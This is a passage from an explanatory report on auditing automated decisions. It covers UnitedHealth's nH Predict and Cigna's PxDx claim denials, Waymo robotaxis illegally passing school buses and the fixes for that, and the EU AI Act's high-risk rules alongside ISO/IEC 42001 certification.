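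Even on this account, the tool can affect the outcome, because it influences when a case might reach a doctor who can end coverage. An auditor could look at patients who had an unexpected setback, such as an infection, after the tool predicted their discharge date. If their coverage still ended on the predicted date, the doctors were probably not basing their decisions on the patients' condition. A close match between predicted and actual end dates across all patients would not prove much, since an accurate forecast would also produce one.

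In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's promise, in its insurance documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court therefore has to determine who made the decisions, which is a compliance question, but it does not have to establish how accurate the tool is.

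That distinction shaped what UnitedHealth had to hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March divides the material roughly like this:

| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth need not disclose |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
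| Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where naviHealth does not use the tool |
| Government investigations into its use of AI for care after a hospital stay | Internal investigations into its other algorithms and AI tools |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors involved | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
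| Its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and the members' names | |
| Which staff helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class | The same information for the whole class |

An evaluator would want the source code and data, but these can't show whether a doctor made a particular decision. The exclusion of facilities that naviHealth reviewed without nH Predict is a greater loss. The court cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because both were introduced together, the increase could come from the tool or from naviHealth's stricter reviewing in general. The excluded facilities would help to separate these two causes. The court excluded them because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that they were relevant.

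The order also does not specify how to choose the 300 patients, so they may not be a random sample.

UnitedHealth received an extension until 29 April (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, repeats the company's denials of the plaintiffs' allegations. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027.

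### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The 90% in the complaint is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed, as Potter points out. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. If a successful appeal always means the denial was wrong, and a failed one that it was right, then

*a* × *r* ≤ error rate of all denials ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

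With the complaint's figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage industry are somewhat more informative. Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that over 80% of those appeals succeeded. By the same calculation, between about 10% and 98% of the denials would be overturned if all were appealed. Even the lower end is about 300,000 requests.

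How closely the reversal rate matches the true rate of wrong denials depends on who appeals. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate an overestimate. But the sickest patients may be least able to appeal, and some of them have strong cases too. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, since the patient's doctor may have sent in records that the reviewer never had.

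A congressional letter to Cigna made a similar inference. According to ProPublica, the letter cited a reversal rate of about 80% for another type of denial and suggested that, if the rate was similar in Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. But even an 80% reversal rate for PxDx itself would describe only the patients who appealed, and Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate by drawing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

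### What the rules require of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has some of the most specific wording on human review. It applies when a health plan uses AI, an algorithm "or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary, before, during or after treatment. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may decide whether care is necessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and the plan must let state regulators inspect the tool.

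Under this wording, it would not matter whether PxDx counts as AI. The reported batches date from 2022, before the law existed, but signing 50 denials in ten seconds would now be very hard to reconcile with the law. The law does not cover every health plan. Employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves mostly fall outside state insurance law, even if an insurer runs the plan, and Medicare Advantage has its own federal rules.

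Those rules require a physician or other appropriate health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs expertise in the relevant field of medicine, but not necessarily the same specialty as the treating doctor. The plan must base the decision on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, said that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care. The plan may not end coverage based on the prediction alone, and must first reassess the patient's condition.

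Neither set of rules requires a minimum review time or defines what counts as considering a record. Both list what the reviewer has to take into account, and an auditor can check a review against those lists.

### How an auditor could test the review

The quickest test is to check how long the reviewer spent on each case. A very short time can refute a claim of individual review, since nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. A longer time can't confirm the claim, because a doctor may leave a file open during lunch, and an insurer that expects the test could make its software wait two minutes before accepting a signature. An auditor should look at the spread of times as well as the average. If half of all cases take two seconds and half take ten minutes, the average is about five minutes, even though half the cases were signed too quickly for anyone to have reviewed them.

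Insurers may already record how long reviewers spend on each case. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracks the minutes its doctors spend on cases. One of them, Debby Day, said her managers had told her to work faster or risk losing her job. Day had been finding mistakes in files prepared by nurses. In one, the nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. An audit should also cover pressure to work faster, because it may explain why reviewers stop checking files carefully.

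Access logs show which documents the reviewer opened, and whether that was before or after the signature. If a doctor denied a claim without opening any clinical record, and the screen showed no summary of one, the doctor cannot have considered the patient's history. But a log entry showing that a record was opened doesn't prove that the doctor read it. Some software loads every document when a case appears, and the log would then list every document as opened for every denial. The auditor has to find out what triggers a log entry before relying on it.

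An auditor could also count how often reviewers overrule the software. Suppose the software recommends 10,000 denials and the doctors overrule four. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, the doctors missed at least 496 of 500 errors. But if only one in 2,000 was wrong, there were five errors, and the doctors may have caught four of them. The auditor therefore needs to know the software's error rate to interpret the count. Comparing reviewers avoids part of this problem. If the insurer assigns cases at random and one doctor overrules 6% while the others overrule almost none, differences between the cases are unlikely to explain it. However, reviewers who know about the test can overrule a few cases just to appear careful.

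Independent clinicians can supply the missing error rate by reviewing a random sample of denials. They would decide each case again from the records available at the time, without seeing the original decision. Suppose they would have approved 60 of 400 denials, or 15%. If two such clinicians disagree in 12% of cases, much of that 15% may reflect ordinary differences of opinion. The review measures whether the decisions were right, so it can't establish that a doctor made them.

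Planted cases test the reviewers' attention more directly. The auditor queues fictitious claims for which the software recommends denial but the records clearly support the treatment. If the reviewers approve all 59 wrong denials, the auditor can use the sample-size formula for the lender's disclosures to conclude with 95% confidence that they catch fewer than 5% of such errors.

This test needs the insurer's cooperation, and reviewers may hear about it or spot a planted case because the patient has no billing history. A reviewer who catches an obvious error, such as the wrong patient's name, may still miss a subtle one. The main limitation is that planted cases measure only how reviewers behave during the test. To find out whether they read the files last year, an auditor has to go back to the timings and access logs, if the insurer kept them.

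### The insurance commissioners' evaluation tool

US states regulate most private insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In March 2026, 12 states began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of forms that regulators can send to insurers of all kinds. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists the tool's four parts. In Exhibit A, the insurer states how much it uses AI. In Exhibit B, it describes its governance, as a narrative or a checklist. Exhibit C is for details of high-risk systems, and Exhibit D is for details of the data that models use.

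One set of industry comments published by the NAIC calls for dropping Exhibit D as too burdensome and unclear. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted the forms to exclude algorithms that don't make decisions on their own. According to minutes from the NAIC (2026), the regulators refused because such systems still influence the people who decide. With that exclusion, an insurer could have left a tool like nH Predict off the forms by arguing that a doctor signs the decision.

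The forms might still miss a system like PxDx. The regulators kept an existing definition of an "AI system", and an insurer that regards code matching as simple sorting may not report it. California's wording, "other software tool", leaves less room for that argument.

The forms also collect the insurer's own description of its systems. If an insurer writes in Exhibit C that a physician reviews every denial, the regulator learns only how the control is supposed to work. To check whether physicians actually review each denial, an examiner would have to request a sample of denials with their timings and access logs.

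The pilot was due to end in September 2026. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reports that a revised version, Tool 5.0, was to go out for 30 days of public comment that month, and the law firm Fenwick expected the commissioners to adopt the tool at their November meeting.

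## Robotaxis and stopped school buses: safe on average and in breach of a rule

Passing a stopped school bus happens in public, where a camera can record it, so this breach is much easier to prove than an insurer's failure to review a claim. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has published evidence that its driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers. Yet its cars repeatedly passed school buses in Austin, Texas, while children were getting on or off.

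Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers coming from either direction to stop before they reach a school bus that has stopped for students with its visual signal on. They may go on only when the bus moves off, its driver waves them on, or the signal stops. Traffic on the opposite side of a divided road is exempt. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, all 50 states have laws of this kind. Two people who watch the same video will nearly always agree on whether a car broke the rule, so the rule is a better criterion than most in the earlier cases.

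### From the first report to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, learned of it from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no reports from the manufacturer. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

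The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had cameras on all 519 buses, but its police had heard nothing about Waymo from the bus drivers. The police reviewed the footage only after the Atlanta report, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A letter from the district's lawyers, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counted 19 violations by 20 November, or about 1.5 a week since school began in August. In one, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo declined.

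Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software is designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because the software wrongly classified it as blocking the bus. Waymo fixed the fault with a software update, as manufacturers do in many medical device recalls, and installed it in all its cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

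The filing attributes 12 citations to this fault, the last on 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by that date, so the fault may not explain all of them.

### Violations after the fix

Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. These five cases don't prove the district's conclusion that the updates were not working, because the cars may not have had the fix yet. All 19 violations had happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and some cars did not get the fix until the 17th. To settle the question, an auditor would need to know which software each of the five cars was running.

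Later violations are better evidence. On 1 December, two weeks after the last car got its update, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped for nearly a minute, as FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reports. The district then lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the total was 24.

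The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a violation on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

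The immediate cause of this violation was a person's wrong answer, so the November fix could have worked as intended and still not prevented it. Waymo had corrected one cause, but the rule prohibits passing the bus for any reason.

By 9 March, the district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo, which paid each one on time, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation on 25 March.

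In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and that it has received no citations since March.

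The violations continued after the fix, but they may have become less frequent. If there were 20 in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. At least 19 of Austin's first 25 tickets were for violations before the fix was complete, whereas most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it, so NHTSA has presumably counted many incidents that Austin did not ticket. The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

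### The crash comparisons

In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a comparison of the company's driverless cars with human drivers in Traffic Injury Prevention. It covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. The researchers estimated the human crash rate from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, adjusting for unreported crashes and for where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. CBS News reports that the company has since claimed a fivefold reduction in all injury crashes.

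The researchers work for the company, although outsiders can check much of the crash data because NHTSA publishes it. The human crash rate depends on an estimate of unreported crashes. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. The study can show little about deaths because they are rare, at roughly one per 80 million miles for human drivers in the US. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole difference in injuries.

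The study's data end seven months before the faulty software release, but a later study would probably have found much the same, since none of the violations that Waymo linked to the fault led to a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. A crash comparison would include that event but leave out the 24 violations Austin had recorded by then. Waymo's cars can have a much better crash record than human drivers and still break the school bus rule every week. If passing buses puts children at risk, the crash figures will show it only after a car hits someone.

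### Choosing the denominator

At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 25 million miles while Austin's cameras recorded the first 19 violations. The resulting low rate of one violation per 1.3 million miles is a poor measure of compliance, because it combines miles from every city where Waymo operates with violations from Austin alone, and most of those miles had no stopped bus to pass. Waymo could halve the rate by doubling its total mileage with night driving, without changing how its cars treat buses.

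A better denominator is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo has publicly claimed "thousands" of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026).

Suppose the true figure is 3,000 encounters a week, 200 of them in Austin. Dividing Austin's 1.5 weekly violations by all 3,000 encounters gives 0.05%. Dividing them by Austin's 200 encounters gives 0.75%, which is 15 times as high. Only the second figure is a violation rate, because its violations and encounters are from the same city.

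Someone also has to define an encounter, and a definition based on the car's own log may miss some. If the software fails to recognise a bus, or a remote assistant wrongly tells the car that there is no bus with active signals, the log may show neither an encounter nor a violation. An auditor could avoid this problem by matching the times and places at which buses extended their stop arms with the positions of Waymo's cars.

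Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped school bus. Waymo said in December 2025 that its fix had made its cars better than humans at these encounters, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 illegal passes are about 0.7% of that half-year figure. Its cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses. The district's figures alone can't show whether they did, because the cameras count the vehicles that pass illegally and not those that stop.

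### Testing whether a correction worked

The recall filing shows that Waymo installed the fix in every car after what the company called "successful validation". Somebody has to examine later encounters with stopped school buses to find out whether the fix worked on the road.

If none of them was a violation, the formula from the lender example gives the highest violation rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. The last column multiplies that rate by the assumed 3,000 encounters a week.

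| Encounters without a violation | True rate is below about | Violations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90 a week |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9 a week |
| 36,000 | 0.008% | 1 every four weeks |

A thousand encounters without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate six times the one Austin was recording before the fix. At 3,000 encounters a week, it would take 12 weeks without a violation to support a claim that violations happen less than once every four weeks.

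A small test can also show no violations even without a fix. If the cars' old failure rate was 0.5% and they met a bus 100 times in the parking lot, they would still stop every time in about 61% of such tests. A parking lot also leaves out much of what happens on a street. On 12 January, for example, four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo car was waiting.

Violations continued in Austin, but at a lower recorded rate. The district counted five more between mid-November and mid-January, which is about 0.8 a week over roughly six school weeks, compared with 1.5 before. If the true rate had stayed at 1.5, there would still have been about a 12% chance of five or fewer, so these figures are weak evidence that the fix helped.

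Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March could be stronger evidence. At 200 encounters a week in Austin, about 20 school weeks would give 4,000 encounters without a citation and a violation rate below about 0.075%, a tenth of the earlier figure. However, the calculation assumes that someone chose the period in advance, and this one starts just after a known violation. It also assumes that the car stopped in every encounter without a citation, which is only reasonable where buses have working cameras and somebody reviews the footage.

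### Whether the law allows any violations

The Texas statute allows for no error rate. Each illegal pass is a separate violation, whether the fleet commits one in every 100 encounters with a stopped school bus or one in every 100,000.

Individual drivers who pass a stopped school bus are usually fined. Austin mails its citations to the vehicle's registered owner, so Waymo gets the same ticket as anyone else, typically $300. Texas courts can also suspend a repeat offender's licence. A Georgia legislator quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) points out that penalties like this are designed for licensed drivers.

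Federal regulators have powers over a fleet that they lack over individual drivers. People pass school buses for many different reasons, which a vehicle recall can't fix. But when 3,067 cars run the same software, NHTSA can treat a fault in it as a safety defect and require the company to correct every car. It can also demand records, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day if the company fails to respond. Federal law defines a safety defect in terms of unreasonable risk, so the defect standard allows some failures, unlike the traffic rule.

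A Waymo manager told Good Morning America that people shouldn't "expect perfection", but also said that the cars must follow the rules of the road as well as operate safely. Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo should keep its cars away from buses that are loading or unloading until it can prove to school districts that it has completely solved the problem. During the pause that Austin requested, which covers about eight hours a day, some passengers would presumably travel with human drivers, who crash more often. Waymo's crash record is therefore a reason to let it keep operating during those hours, but it is not a defence against the tickets, because the statute does not excuse a driver for being safer than average.

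### Records that Waymo did not control

Waymo says its own monitoring detected the first violation caused by the fault, on 22 September, and that its engineers traced the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. If so, its internal controls partly worked. But outsiders learned of the problem from the Atlanta video and Austin's bus cameras. NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, so a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not normally appear in those reports.

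The cameras gave the district a count of violations that Waymo could not edit, which the district could use to challenge the company's assurance that the updates were in place. But only Waymo's records can show how often its cars stopped correctly, which software each car was running, and how the remote assistants responded. NHTSA's request in December 2025 covered most of this, including video of each incident and of any remote assistance. An auditor would need both sets of records and should investigate any violation that appears in the district's footage but not in Waymo's files.

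Waymo's fleet has grown since then, and auditors have more rules to check. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. To verify that both problems were fixed, an auditor would have to count encounters with closed lanes and with police officers directing traffic, because a clean record around school buses is not evidence of compliance in either situation.

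## The EU AI Act and management-system certificates

The EU's AI Act will require many companies to keep the kind of records that US regulators had to request from Waymo, but as of December 2026 those duties do not yet apply to anyone. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its most detailed rules concern "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines in two ways. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product provides for a check by an outside body, as it does for many medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking students' work and remote biometric identification, for instance by face.

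### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. They delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

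The postponement covers the definition of a high-risk system, the requirements for logs, human oversight and quality management, and the duties of deployers. The articles on monitoring after sale and on serious incidents are in another chapter, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, so they presumably have no practical effect until the definition of those systems applies. An auditor examining recruitment software today could check it against data protection law, anti-discrimination law or the employer's own policy, but not against these parts of the AI Act.

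Other parts already apply. They include the bans on certain practices, the rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An auditor will need a system's version history to find out whether the law applies. This could be hard to determine for software that changes a little every week, because each update may look insignificant on its own.

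### What companies will have to show

| Article | Who is responsible | What they must have |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | The logs under their control, kept for at least six months |
| 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | A design that lets people oversee the system, and competent people assigned to do so |
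| 17 | Provider | A written quality management system |
| 72 | Provider | A plan for monitoring performance after sale, and the resulting data |
| 73 | Provider | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

Article 12 says the logs are for purposes such as identifying risks and helping the provider and deployer monitor the system. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A recruitment tool that logged every score but not what the recruiter saw might therefore satisfy the wording. The article also doesn't require the logs to be protected against later editing.

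The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a yearly audit. If a fault affects a system from March to May and an auditor arrives the following January, a deployer that keeps only six months of logs will have none from before July, so no sample of them can include the fault. Other laws may require longer retention, but data protection law can also lead companies to delete personal data early. Providers must keep their technical and quality documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An inspector in 2035 may therefore be able to read a provider's 2028 test plan long after the system's logs from that year have been deleted.

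Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Training files and job descriptions can show that the deployer appointed someone suitable, but not that this person considered a particular case, which was also the problem with the insurers' medical directors. The rule for remote biometric identification is again easier to test. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, so an auditor can count the matches that only one person confirmed.

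The quality management system in Article 17 consists of written policies and procedures on 13 subjects, including testing, data management, changes to the AI system and accountability. Under the amendments, small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may meet some of these requirements in a simplified way.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. This goes further than the general US rules for medical devices, which do not require manufacturers to measure accuracy in use at regular intervals. Deployers will hold much of the performance data that providers need. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before providers' first deadline.

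A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider has ten days to report a death and two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure. A recruitment tool that unlawfully screened out women could qualify, but someone would first have to notice the discrimination, which is hard to do when each rejection looks like any other.

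### Two routes to conformity

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act, sign an EU declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The simpler route is internal control, in which the provider does the whole assessment:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, logging, oversight and accuracy.
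3. It checks that the development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation.

The other route involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. It audits the provider's quality procedures and examines the technical documentation the provider submits for each system. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can get access to the training and test data where necessary, and to the model as a last resort. If the procedures and documentation meet the requirements, it issues certificates, which last up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product.

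After certification, the provider must tell the notified body about planned changes to the quality system, and about changes to the AI system that could affect its compliance or purpose. The notified body also periodically audits the provider to make sure it still applies its procedures, and may retest the certified systems. The Act does not set a frequency for these audits. Davis and colleagues object that it also offers little guidance on where in an AI system audits should take place, who should be involved and which qualities to assess.

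Which route a provider takes depends on the kind of system:

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and the other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | Internal control |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Internal control is possible if the provider has fully applied EU harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | The product's existing procedure, extended to the AI Act's requirements |
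| AI in machinery, cars, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I | The rules for that product, outside most of the AI Act |

For products in Section A, the amended Act explicitly includes an assessment of the quality management system and later periodic audits. A manufacturer may be able to avoid assessment by an outside body if the product's own law allows it, but only by applying harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

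The first row contains most of the uses discussed in the earlier sections on hiring and lending. An employer in New York City needs a narrow independent audit of its hiring tool, while the vendor of the same tool in the EU will do its own assessment against a much wider range of requirements. A provider may even conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, unless the system profiles people. New York employers make a similar decision about their own tools, but the European provider must document its reasons, register the system and show the assessment to an authority on request.

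### A recruitment tool that the employer changes

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The vendor tests it on applications for office jobs, completes the internal control procedure and declares conformity in January 2028. Its instructions tell employers that a recruiter must read every application before rejecting it. One employer receives 8,000 applications that year. In March it adds a script that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 40, and by December the script has rejected 2,500 people.

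The vendor's declaration is still accurate about the product it sold. But the employer has stopped following the instructions for use, which breaches Article 26, and 2,500 people were rejected without the human review that the vendor's assessment relied on. The vendor's conformity file would not show this. An auditor would need the employer's change records, the scores, the rejection emails and a log of which applications the recruiters opened.

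The employer may also have become a provider. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The script arguably qualifies because it removes the human oversight. The case would be stronger if the employer had also retrained the model on its own past hires to rank warehouse workers. As a provider, the employer would need its own conformity assessment, quality management system and monitoring plan. The vendor would no longer count as the provider of that version, but under the 2026 amendments it must normally supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give the technical access needed for testing.

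According to Davis and colleagues, it is unclear how large a modification has to be to trigger these duties. The employer will judge first, and it has an incentive to consider its changes minor. A vendor can avoid some of the uncertainty by describing planned changes in its original assessment, much as a device maker does in a change control plan for the FDA.

No outside body has to visit this vendor or employer regularly, because recruitment tools go through internal control. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and investigate. The Commission's AI Office will have this role for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the very large platforms. For the platforms, it will start from the yearly platform audits. The office can order a company to preserve data and may appoint independent auditors to help it. These powers could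 produce good evidence of compliance in use, but only about the companies that an authority decides to examine.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. Both providers and deployers can use it.

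The organisation first decides which activities the management system covers. It then has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as event logs and suppliers. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so in a "statement of applicability". The audited organisation therefore partly sets its own criteria, as with the platforms' benchmarks.

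A certification body carries out the audit under two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, including what the auditors must know about the technology. A certification body may not advise a client on its management system and then certify it.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and decide whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and inspect records to find out whether the organisation follows its procedures. The organisation must correct any major failing before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full audit before renewal.

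Certifiers do not have to visit every site. Under a widely used rule from the International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that supervise certifiers, the minimum sample of similar sites in a first audit is the square root of their number. For a yearly surveillance audit, it is 0.6 times the square root. If a company had 25 similar offices, auditors following these minimums would visit five in the first year and three in each of the next two, besides the head office, so they would see at most 11 of the 25 before renewal. They choose some sites at random and others because of their risks.

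The general standard requires "appropriate sampling" of records but doesn't specify a sample size. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems and the auditors inspect the impact assessments for three, chosen at random. If only the recruitment tool lacks an assessment, the auditors have a 3 in 40 chance, or 7.5%, of finding the gap. A sample of three may be acceptable for judging whether the company generally does its assessments, but it is very weak evidence about the recruitment tool. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the client that they saw only a sample and that this leaves some uncertainty.

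A certificate confirms that the management system met the standard for the activities and places in its scope. It gives no error rate and does not confirm that any one AI system passed a test or complied with any law. The general standard forbids companies to put the certification mark on a product or use it in any other way that suggests the product conforms. A customer who wants to rely on a certificate should first read the scope. If it covers "development of recruitment software" in Dublin, the auditors may never have looked at how the company runs that software for its customers.

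A management-system certificate stays valid for up to three years after the audit, during which the company may replace every model it uses. An ISAE 3000 opinion, by contrast, covers only a past date or period.

### Harmonised standards

ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, which means being treated as meeting a requirement unless somebody shows otherwise. Only harmonised standards give that presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission reviews each standard and must publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal before it gives the presumption. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still help a provider, since some of the same procedures will also serve for Article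 17, but the provider has to show that they meet the Act.

The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the standards organisations missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, was ready. CEN-CENELEC, which wrote the standard, announced its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert dates its recognition in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard is specifically for providers, and Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft was designed to cover all of Article 17.

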